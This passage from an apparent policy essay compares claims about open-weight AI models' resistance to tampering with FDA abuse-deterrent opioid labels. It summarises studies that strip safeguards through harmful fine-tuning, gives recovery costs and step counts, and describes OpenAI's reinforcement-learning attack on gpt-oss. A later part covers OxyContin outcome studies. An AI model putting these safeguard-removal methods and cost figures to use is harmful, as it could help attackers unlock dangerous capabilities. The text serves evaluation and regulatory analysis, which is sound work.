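Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack, the best safeguards added after pretraining last for several hundred steps. Part of this gap arises because the first figure is in examples and the second is in steps, and training software usually processes a batch of examples at each step. With 32 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples make only about 310 steps. *TamperBench*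 (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look wider than the original wording supports. But the difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap, because TAR's fall from 5,000 steps to hundreds is measured only in steps.

Newer defences have not closed the gap. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which trains a model against long simulated attacks with less computation than TAR by reusing each attack for many updates. Its developers report that, compared with the next-best method, PATCHER cut the rate of harmful answers after tampering by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three sets of test questions, but those figures cover only one of the three datasets they used for the attacks. With the dataset that was hardest to resist, the reductions were about 6%,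 38% and 16%. On one set of questions, 71% of attempts still succeeded with that dataset.

In the same experiments, TAR did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning on every measure. The model was much smaller than the one TAR's developers had used, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a regulator who read only one of these papers could conclude that TAR was either the best defence available or worse than no defence, depending on the paper.

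### TamperBench: the same attacks on 21 models

Developers of defences each choose their own attacks, questions and model, so readers can rarely compare results from different papers. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put many models through the same tests. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR and circuit breaking.

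The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which can weaken safeguards by accident. Six trained it on harmful material in various ways, and one interfered with its internal activity without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and method, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. This search, which made more than 7,500 attempts in total, imitates an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

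A grading program called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attempt counted only if the altered model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search tends to favour models that have lost much of their general ability. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It complied readily but may have become too incompetent to help anyone do harm.

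Tampering raised the worst-case score of each of the 21 models above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score for its Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Some of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Similarly, reducing the amount of active drug in a painkiller could deter abuse but would also make it less effective for patients.

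The defences did somewhat better against accidents. CRL, a relative of circuit breaking, lowered the average harmfulness after innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though its worst case was 0.87, almost the same as without it. The researchers also tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack lowered one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences they tuned kept any model below 0.82. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might value protection against accidents, but it would be a mistake to sell it as resistance to misuse.

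In a smaller trial, larger models were no harder to tamper with. After 30 attempts per method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

TamperBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests in general. A compliant answer can still be wrong, so a high score does not show that the model could help build a weapon. The experiments also leave out models with filtered training data, for which developers have reported the greatest resistance.

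### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. The filter first searched each document for words from a list of biological terms. About 92% of the documents passed without further review. A small language model then reviewed the rest and discarded those it classed as dangerous. The strictest version skipped the language model and removed every document the word list had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

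The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was designed to remove. That is more than ten times as many steps as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless text did not restore the missing biology knowledge either.

The researchers also suggest that filtering works less well against toxic language because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. The researchers tried to improve on filtering by training models on false biology, but found no convincing benefit. Sometimes the false documents raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because they taught the models to guess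 better.

A filtered model can still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt. The researchers produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking resisted even though the answer was in the prompt, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

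How much this matters is debatable. *Deep Ignorance* points out that anyone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do. A model that knows the field may likewise find and combine documents better than one that doesn't. If so, filtering would still provide some protection. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

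The figure of 10,000 steps also comes from the developers' own test. It is based on four fine-tuning runs, whereas TamperBench allowed 40 attempts for each method, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more knowledge. Their measure of knowledge is also crude. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so they had to remove many questions that a model could guess. They were right to check, because high scores from guessing would have hidden the filter's effect.

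### What it cost to restore filtered protein models

On 26 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). It studies filtering in ESM-2, a widely used design for models that learn from proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain, much as a text model learns by predicting words. Biologists use such models to predict, among other things, how a mutation will affect a protein.

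The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins and about as good with other proteins. Only the two largest filtered models were clearly worse at making predictions about mutations in viral proteins. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because unfiltered models improved more with size than filtered ones did.

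The loss was uneven across virus families. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the drop in the filling-in task. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations. Regulators therefore learn little about which abilities a model has lost from a developer's claim to have "removed viral data".

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, recovery on the filling-in task took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, at a cost the researchers put at $47 to $79. Recovery on the predictions about mutations took about a third as much computing. The researchers checked for side effects in the 650-million-parameter model, which lost a little of its skill with non-viral proteins, but far less than it regained with viral ones.

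At the same rates, the cost of recovery rose with model size, from roughly $1 for the model with 150 million parameters to $15 for the one with 650 million. Larger models had more to catch up on, although they did learn faster from each example. The researchers had expected this faster learning to reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed.

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. That estimate extrapolates the results by a factor of more than 300, which is too far to be reliable, but it shows that a recovery cost means little unless the developer also gives the model's size.

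The experiments have other limits. The researchers trained each model only once and tried only one general kind of tampering, so cheaper ways to undo the safeguards may exist. They measured how well the models predict viral proteins, but no test yet shows how dangerous a given level of that skill is. Their cost figure excludes finding and preparing the data, although most of the relevant proteins are in public databases.

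Restricting access to those databases might help, but perhaps only partly. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of measurements and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

### Why 10,000 steps sounds stronger than $100

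In each training step, the software processes a batch of data and then adjusts the weights once. Whoever runs the training chooses the batch size. In the *Deep Ignorance* attacks a batch held up to about 33,000 tokens, and in the protein study it held about 262,000. With the larger batches, training on the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* would have taken about 1,200 steps instead of more than 9,000. A developer could therefore report more steps by testing with smaller batches.

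Tokens are a better unit, since they measure how much material the model processed, but a token count still needs a comparison. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, 305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the pretraining total, though it sounds enormous to someone outside the field. In the protein study, recovery took less than 0.5 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The natural upper limit for tamper resistance is the effort needed to train a comparable model from scratch, because beyond that an attacker has no reason to start from the safeguarded one. Both results are far below that limit.

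The financial cost is easier to judge, but estimates depend on how one reads the source. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, a newer type than the H100. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs and put one full run at close to 10 processor hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Other estimates of about $200 probably count all 34 processor hours, which would cost $170 at the same rate. Those estimates would be right for a single attack if each run took 17 hours, which the paper's wording does not rule out.

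Maiwald and colleagues regard 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, while *Deep Ignorance* presents them as a number the models withstood. If the models had not fully regained that knowledge by then, an attacker would have to pay for more steps. This would probably not be much of an obstacle because, as *Deep Ignorance* concedes, anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

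| Unit | Figure for the *Deep Ignorance* attacks | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Up to 10,000 | The amount of text in each step |
| Tokens | 305 million | The size of the model and the price of computing |
| Processor time | About 10 or 34 hours | Failed attempts and the attacker's skill |
| Money for computing | About $50 or $170 | The cost of obtaining suitable data |
| Money for data | More than $200,000 to create WMDP's datasets and questions | Whether cheaper data would do |

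"Under $100" can be misleading in the other direction, because it is the price of one successful run by people who already know what they are doing. An attacker who needed 40 attempts at $50 each would spend $2,000. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* also had ideal material, because they fine-tuned the models on the documents from which the researchers had drawn the filter's word list. A real attacker would have to assemble something similar. The researchers think this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, though they say that how data quality affects the result is not well understood. For proteins, public databases already contain most of the data an attacker would need.

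Skill is the hardest part of this effort to measure. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. The framework is a joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the model developer Z.AI. Their argument is probably true of the tampering itself, but people who copy an altered model need only enough skill to download and run it. Professional researchers carried out the experiments above, so the results do not show how a beginner would fare.

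### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to include several kinds of tampering. In TamperBench, the most effective method overall produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who used only that method would have underestimated the worst case for the other seven. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity with much less effort than fine-tuning takes, and without changing the weights. A model trained on filtered data should be tested with a supplied document as well as with further training, since the two tests gave opposite results in *Deep Ignorance*.

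For each method, testers should also try different settings, repeat the attack with the data in a different order, and report the worst result along with the range. A safeguard that withstands four attempts out of five has failed, because an attacker can keep the altered model from the successful attempt. The FDA applies a similar principle when it requires companies' studies on people to use the drug manipulation that was most effective in the laboratory.

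The altered model must still work, or the test will count broken models as dangerous ones. Testers should also test the safeguarded model before tampering and compare it with a version that has no safeguard. The protein study did this well, because the researchers trained unfiltered models of every size and could define recovery exactly. Developers of commercial models rarely publish an unfiltered version, and training one would be expensive. They may have to test the filter on pairs of smaller models and argue that the result applies to the larger one.

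Outside testers should repeat developers' tests. Developers know their own safeguards best, and TAR's developers added attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version, but developers also decide when to stop looking. Tests can go wrong without bad faith. The errors that Qi and colleagues found in the RepNoise test came from a fixed order in the training data that nobody had thought to vary. The FDA's reviewers see a drug company's full data before the label appears, but most developers of leading open-weight models had not even published their own tampering tests when Casper and colleagues surveyed them. The only pre-release exception the researchers knew of was gpt-oss.

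Independence is also a matter of degree. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute took part in both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, but the protein study was less favorable to filtering. The difference came less from who did the testing than from the decision to measure how much effort full recovery takes.

Even a good test covers only the attacks that somebody tried, so the claim has to name them. Qi and colleagues suggest the ratings for domestic safes as a model. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not mean that the safe is burglar-proof, and a buyer with more to protect can ask for a safe rated for a longer time or against better tools. Booster's developers could similarly claim that one version of their defence greatly reduced harmful answers from one Qwen model after 64 steps of fine-tuning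 on data that was 2% harmful. That claim would be accurate, and a buyer could see how little protection the defence offers against someone willing to take a few hundred steps.

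## Measuring what a tampered model can do, and against what comparison

The difficulty of removing a safeguard matters only if the model can do serious harm without it. Drug companies run studies on people to measure what an abuser gets from a manipulated pill, and an AI developer can similarly tamper with its own model and measure what the model can then do. Such a test is relevant to two of the five claims a developer can make: that the model is not dangerous even after tampering, and that it adds little to what is already available.

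### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by counting how often the unaltered models refused requests.

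The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise, good training software, data on dangerous subjects and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous compared with the original training run, which took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $4 an hour, the run would cost about $8 million.

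The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it questions that call for expert knowledge. In early experiments, it was furthest behind the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a contestant breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

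### What the tampered model could do

Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model has "High" biological capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level and had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached it. A tampered gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would therefore also be below "High".

The table shows the results of OpenAI's four main biology tests. The open models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. A score at the 80th percentile means that only a fifth of the experts scored higher.

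| Test | Expert scores | Tampered gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that experts rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
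| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (a stricter standard) | Lower than both | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Lower | Higher than all three |

Before tampering, gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any. After tampering, it outscored the experts, so the earlier zero reflected only its refusals. On the know-how questions, o3 ranks first in the model card but not in the paper. OpenAI tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss for the two documents, and a one-point difference means little anyway.

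SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the tampered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio still found that it was less reliable than o3 overall and gave shallower answers.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a web browser, but compared it with three open models that had no extra training and, in OpenAI's own tests, no browser. An attacker could improve those models too, so the study probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds. That error is on the cautious side for a claim that the added risk is small. But the study did not measure how dangerous a tampered Kimi K2 would be.

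The attack on gpt-oss may also have fallen short of the worst case. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. The halving seemed to make no difference, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training gpt-oss on the removed documents might have made it more capable. They did not try this, although it is the obvious attack on a filtered model and the one used in *Deep Ignorance*.

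Given 12 attempts at each professional-level cybersecurity challenge, the tampered model improved by less than the margin of error after the extra training and finished 3 percentage points behind o3. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The tampered model left its browser unused 74% of the time, and browsing helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

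An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but would probably attract attention when attacking a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the tampered model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. The company also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release it.

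### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They read an early draft, received details of the training data and had a one-hour session with the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark that uses procedures a model cannot have seen online.

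METR made 17 of the recommendations and later described the limits of its role (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

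METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model "High". It had asked which scores would meet that threshold, and OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 is below the "High" threshold. A drug company also chooses its own margin for a drug-liking study, but it must state that margin in a plan that the FDA can read.

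The conclusion also depended heavily on which tests OpenAI used. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One of the reviewers' urgent recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, which would have left only the three tests on which o3 beat the experts. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed. The conclusion has since become less dependent on a single test, because o3 also falls short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench.

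### Tests of other open-weight models

Casper and colleagues knew of no such test before the release of any other leading open-weight model. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues were still arguing that this testing should become a necessary step. They also want developers to test methods besides fine-tuning, including merging the model with others, compressing it, and training a second model on its answers.

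Z.AI, which helped to write their framework, had published no safety framework of its own for GLM-5.2 when the non-profit SaferAI tested the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks. Tampering would have had no refusals to remove, so SaferAI's ordinary test already showed much of what a tampering test would, although further training might have made the model more capable.

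Outsiders can also strip safeguards themselves. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues stripped them from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They compared each model's dangerous capabilities before and after, and found that the difference grew with model size. A developer therefore cannot assume that the result of tampering with a small model holds for a large one in the same family. Outsiders usually have to wait until the weights are public to run such tests, and by then the results can inform only the next release.

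### A baseline that rises with each release

The models available for comparison with gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still working on it. At first OpenAI mainly compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tampered gpt-oss generally did better. Then other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested both, found them competitive with the tampered gpt-oss, and concluded that its own model would not significantly advance the state of the art. The new releases made it easier to defend the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, although gpt-oss was no safer than before.

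Three hypothetical releases show where this can lead. Suppose a test scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the best open model scores 40. Suppose also that developers describe an increase of up to 5 points as "little added risk", and that experts consider a model seriously dangerous at 52 points or above.

| Release | Score after tampering | Increase over the best open model | Increase over the original 40 |
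|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 55 | 5 | 15 |

Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to have added little, but together they have raised the best open model's score from 40 to 55, past the danger level. Measurement error makes such small increases even easier to overlook, because some of OpenAI's tests had confidence intervals several points wide.

For pills, the same kind of comparison can instead make the standard stricter over time. Suppose experienced users rate an ordinary opioid at 85 when crushed and the first version with a deterrence claim at 70. Under the FDA's comparison rule, the maker of a second, similar pill should test it against that first version. A new pill that scored 75 would improve on the ordinary opioid but might not qualify for a claim. If it scored 65, the next company would have to match 65.

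The two comparisons differ because different people choose the product. A doctor can prescribe the pill that is hardest to abuse, so a pill that is easier to abuse must be justified against that one. Attackers will download the most capable model available, so releasing a weaker model adds little to what they can do. It is therefore reasonable to defend a single release on the grounds that it adds little risk, as long as attackers could use the more capable model just as easily.

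Test scores alone do not settle whether releasing gpt-oss could add risk. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning and of running a model among the factors they left out. Because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it could add risk by giving more people an ability that previously required more equipment. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse biology requests, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks. This comparison has a related weakness, because OpenAI can close an attacker's o3 account but cannot take back a copy of gpt-oss.

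The argument fails over a series of releases, as the example shows. Wallace and colleagues warn that many small steps could bring open models to "High" or beyond, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. The FDA's post-launch studies compare a reformulated drug with both its old version and current products. AI developers could similarly report each model's score against a fixed older model and a published danger level. Developer C would then have to disclose an increase of 15 points and a score above 52.

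A regulator would also have to specify which current model to use as the comparison. Amazon reports that its own Ergo scores 21.3 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of general rather than dangerous ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 35.7 and Mistral Large 4 scores 3.1. All three are open-weight models. On this test, Ergo adds a great deal if the comparison is Mistral's model, but nothing if it is Kimi.

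### How well the tests predict harm

OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss and a drug-liking study both rely on a proxy, which is something easier to measure that should rise and fall with the real outcome. Neither observes the outcome itself, which is someone building a weapon with the model's help or going on to abuse the pill.

The FDA prefers the drug-liking scale because it "appears to correlate most directly with potential for abuse", but its guidance gives no figure for the correlation. It has less confidence in studies that test whether animals can tell one drug from another, because nobody has established that such studies predict how a deterrent affects people. Some liking scores are also hard to interpret. If a crushed pill has a weaker but longer-lasting effect than the ordinary drug, the peak score would not show whether users prefer it.

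Question sets measure misuse less directly than drug-liking studies, which involve people who use opioids for pleasure. No would-be attacker takes part in a question set, and nobody carries out the instructions the model gives. Wallace and colleagues call most of their tests "benign proxies", meaning harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps in a real attack.

OpenAI's judgements suggest that high scores on such tests are weak evidence of danger. On a set of 350 virology questions, every model in its comparison beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 did best. The company still rated o3 below "High". That rating may have been right, because answering a written question is easier than getting an experiment to work, and gpt-oss cannot look at a picture of a failed experiment. But it is unclear what score would count as dangerous if beating experts does not.

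Researchers could test the proxies by comparing how well a group with access to a model and a control group without it perform a task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such trials as a way to measure a model's contribution to real-world risk, but calls the whole field of evaluation methodologically immature and often opaque. OpenAI's paper and model card for gpt-oss report no such trial. To learn how well question sets predict real help, researchers would need to run trials with several models whose scores differ and check whether the higher-scoring models helped people more.

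A regulator can learn more from a low score than from a high one. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly at hacking exercises probably lacks skills that a real attack needs, but that doing well does not prove it could carry one out. However, if a test is so hard that every model scores zero, it cannot show which is more dangerous. OpenAI also tried its models on five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, could complete an attack without hints. The placebo comparison in drug-liking studies guards against the same problem.

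A low score can also go out of date, even though the weights stay the same. The researchers gave gpt-oss only basic tools, and they cite studies in which models did better at hacking when software helped them track their progress and divide up the work. An attacker could build such software years after the release. The scores therefore show the least that the model can do, and a developer who presents them as a worst case is assuming that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

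In August 2025, the abstract of OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ended by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the later conference version says instead that the results led the researchers to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The tests measured ability, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and whether lack of ability is what stops them. OpenAI's results therefore support only a prediction about harm, like the "expected to deter" wording on a drug label.

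## What ten years of follow-up showed about reformulated OxyContin

The FDA could eventually compare the label's prediction about reformulated OxyContin with data on actual abuse. The tablet offered the greatest opportunity to measure change before and after a reformulation because it was the most widely sold abuse-deterrent opioid, according to Traci Green of Brandeis University, who helped review the data, as reported in the medical newspaper The Hospitalist (2020).

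### From approval to the block on generics

Purdue's first application for the new tablet failed. Wolfe (2020), testifying for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, quoted a December 2009 FDA review that gave the reasons. The supporting studies were poor, and Purdue planned to keep selling its 60 and 80 milligram tablets in the old form under the same name, so doctors might have thought the strongest tablets had the deterrent too. According to the review, the deterrent also would not protect people from overdose if they swallowed extra tablets whole. The FDA's outside advisers had generally agreed that a study of abuse in the community was essential.

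The FDA approved the reformulated OxyContin tablet on 5 April 2010. It contains polyethylene oxide, a polymer that makes it harder to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. *Abuse Rates and Routes of Administration* (Butler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2013) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the original on 5 August and began shipping the new one on 9 August. The name stayed the same, and the label did not mention deterrence. By December the new tablet accounted for 91% of prescriptions for brand-name extended-release oxycodone, so researchers had an unusually clear dividing line between the periods before and after the change.

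On 16 April 2013 the FDA approved label wording that the reformulated tablet was "expected" to deter injection and snorting, and blocked generic copies of the original. A generic's maker has to refer to a drug on the FDA's list of approved products, and the agency removes a drug from that list if its maker withdrew it for safety or effectiveness reasons. The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) reasoned that the original relieved pain no better than the new tablet and was easier to abuse by some routes, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

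The same notice says the studies of abuse in the community so far "suggest, but do not confirm, a reduction in non-oral abuse". The FDA therefore blocked the generics mainly because of laboratory and clinical evidence, seven years before its advisers voted on the follow-up studies.

### What the block was worth to Purdue

Karst (2013) pointed out in *“Opioid Spring” Blossoms* that a patent on the original tablet was due to expire on the day of the decision. Without the block, other companies might soon have sold cheap copies of the crushable version. Even with the block, they could in some cases seek approval by another route, but RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, described that route as more expensive.

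DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, studied internal company documents made public through lawsuits. They don't estimate the value of the 2013 decision, but the documents give some idea of how much money was at stake. In late 2003 Purdue had worldwide sales of about $2 billion a year, 80% from OxyContin. A few months later the consultancy McKinsey forecast peak US sales of around $2.9 billion for an "abuse-resistant" version. DiMario and colleagues treat that version as the tablet Purdue later sold, but McKinsey's notes mention the risk of naltrexone leaking out, which suggests a sealed-in antagonist instead of a polymer. The forecast also includes sales that Purdue might have made without any block.

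In January 2005, a McKinsey consultant explained that a new tablet would be worth little by itself. Purdue could patent it, but the old tablet would still "go generic" unless the FDA required all oxycodone products to resist abuse. The FDA never required this, but it blocked copies of the original tablet, which removed much of Purdue's problem. DiMario and colleagues conclude that Purdue pursued the reformulation mainly to protect its market, and slowed the work after winning a patent case in 2006. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other motives because the archive is incomplete.

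A tablet developed for profit can still deter abuse, but the money at stake is a good reason for someone other than the company to check the evidence. The FDA did not grant every request to block generic copies of an original formulation. It refused to do so for Opana ER, Endo's oxymorphone tablet, which already had generic competitors.

### The four required studies

Purdue applied for a label statement that the tablet had reduced abuse in the real world, but withdrew the application. In 2016, the FDA formally required four studies, numbered 3051-1 to 3051-4, none of which was a randomised trial. Purdue submitted its data again more than four years after the withdrawal, according to Pink Sheet's *‘Real World’ Opioid Abuse Data On OxyContin Again Under Review*. The table gives the four studies' main results and the views of the FDA's reviewers in 2020.

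| Study | Data | Comparison drugs | Outcome | Change for OxyContin | FDA reviewers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3051-1 | 66,897 assessments of adults for substance use problems | Extended-release morphine, fast-acting hydrocodone combinations, other strong opioids | Snorting or injecting in the past 30 days | Down by up to 52% | Non-oral abuse fell, but evidence of a fall in overall abuse was not compelling |
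| 3051-2 | 308,465 calls to poison centres | Opioids without deterrents | Calls about intentional exposure | Down by up to 28% | Wider trends might explain the fall |
| 3051-3 | 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment | Opioids without deterrents | Abuse, with no information on route | Down by up to 27% | Mixed and not compelling |
| 3051-4 | Insurance records of 297,836 people given OxyContin and 659,673 given a comparison drug | Extended-release morphine, fentanyl patches, methadone | Fatal and non-fatal overdose | No overall effect | No reduction demonstrated |

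Study 3051-1, which Purdue paid for, produced the best result for the reformulated tablet. *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023) describes the method. People being assessed for treatment at clinics answered a computer questionnaire about which drugs they had abused and how they had taken them. The study used data from the 34 sites, across ten states, that had reported in every quarter. It compared the two years to June 2010 with the four years from January 2011, excluding the six-month changeover.

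Reports of snorting or injecting OxyContin rose from 989 before the reformulation to 2,866 after it. The second period was twice as long, and the number of people assessed must also have grown, because the share reporting such abuse fell. The researchers therefore divided the reports by the number of assessments and, in a separate analysis, by the number of tablets nearby pharmacies had dispensed.

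| Reports of non-oral abuse | Immediate change | Average change over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Per assessment | −52.1% | −30.7% |
| Per tablet dispensed | −32.2% | −29.3% |

News reports that abuse fell by "up to 52%" used the largest of these four figures. The average fall per assessment is a better guide to the lasting effect, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 9.5% to 46.9%, so the true reduction could be modest or large. None of the comparison drugs showed the same pattern. Per tablet dispensed, abuse of extended-release morphine also fell, but not until 2012, and abuse of the mixed group of other strong opioids rose.

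Study 3051-4 dealt with overdoses. Beachler, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin Reformulation*, combined records from three national insurance databases with a national register of deaths. For each group of patients they calculated how the overdose rate had changed since the reformulation, and then divided one change by the other:

ratio = (comparison rate after ÷ comparison rate before) ÷ (OxyContin rate after ÷ OxyContin rate before)

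Suppose overdoses stay at 10 per 1,000 patients a year with the comparison drugs and fall from 10 to 8 with OxyContin. The new rate is 1 times the old one for the comparison drugs and 0.8 times for OxyContin, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the reformulation made no visible difference, and a higher ratio favours the new tablet.

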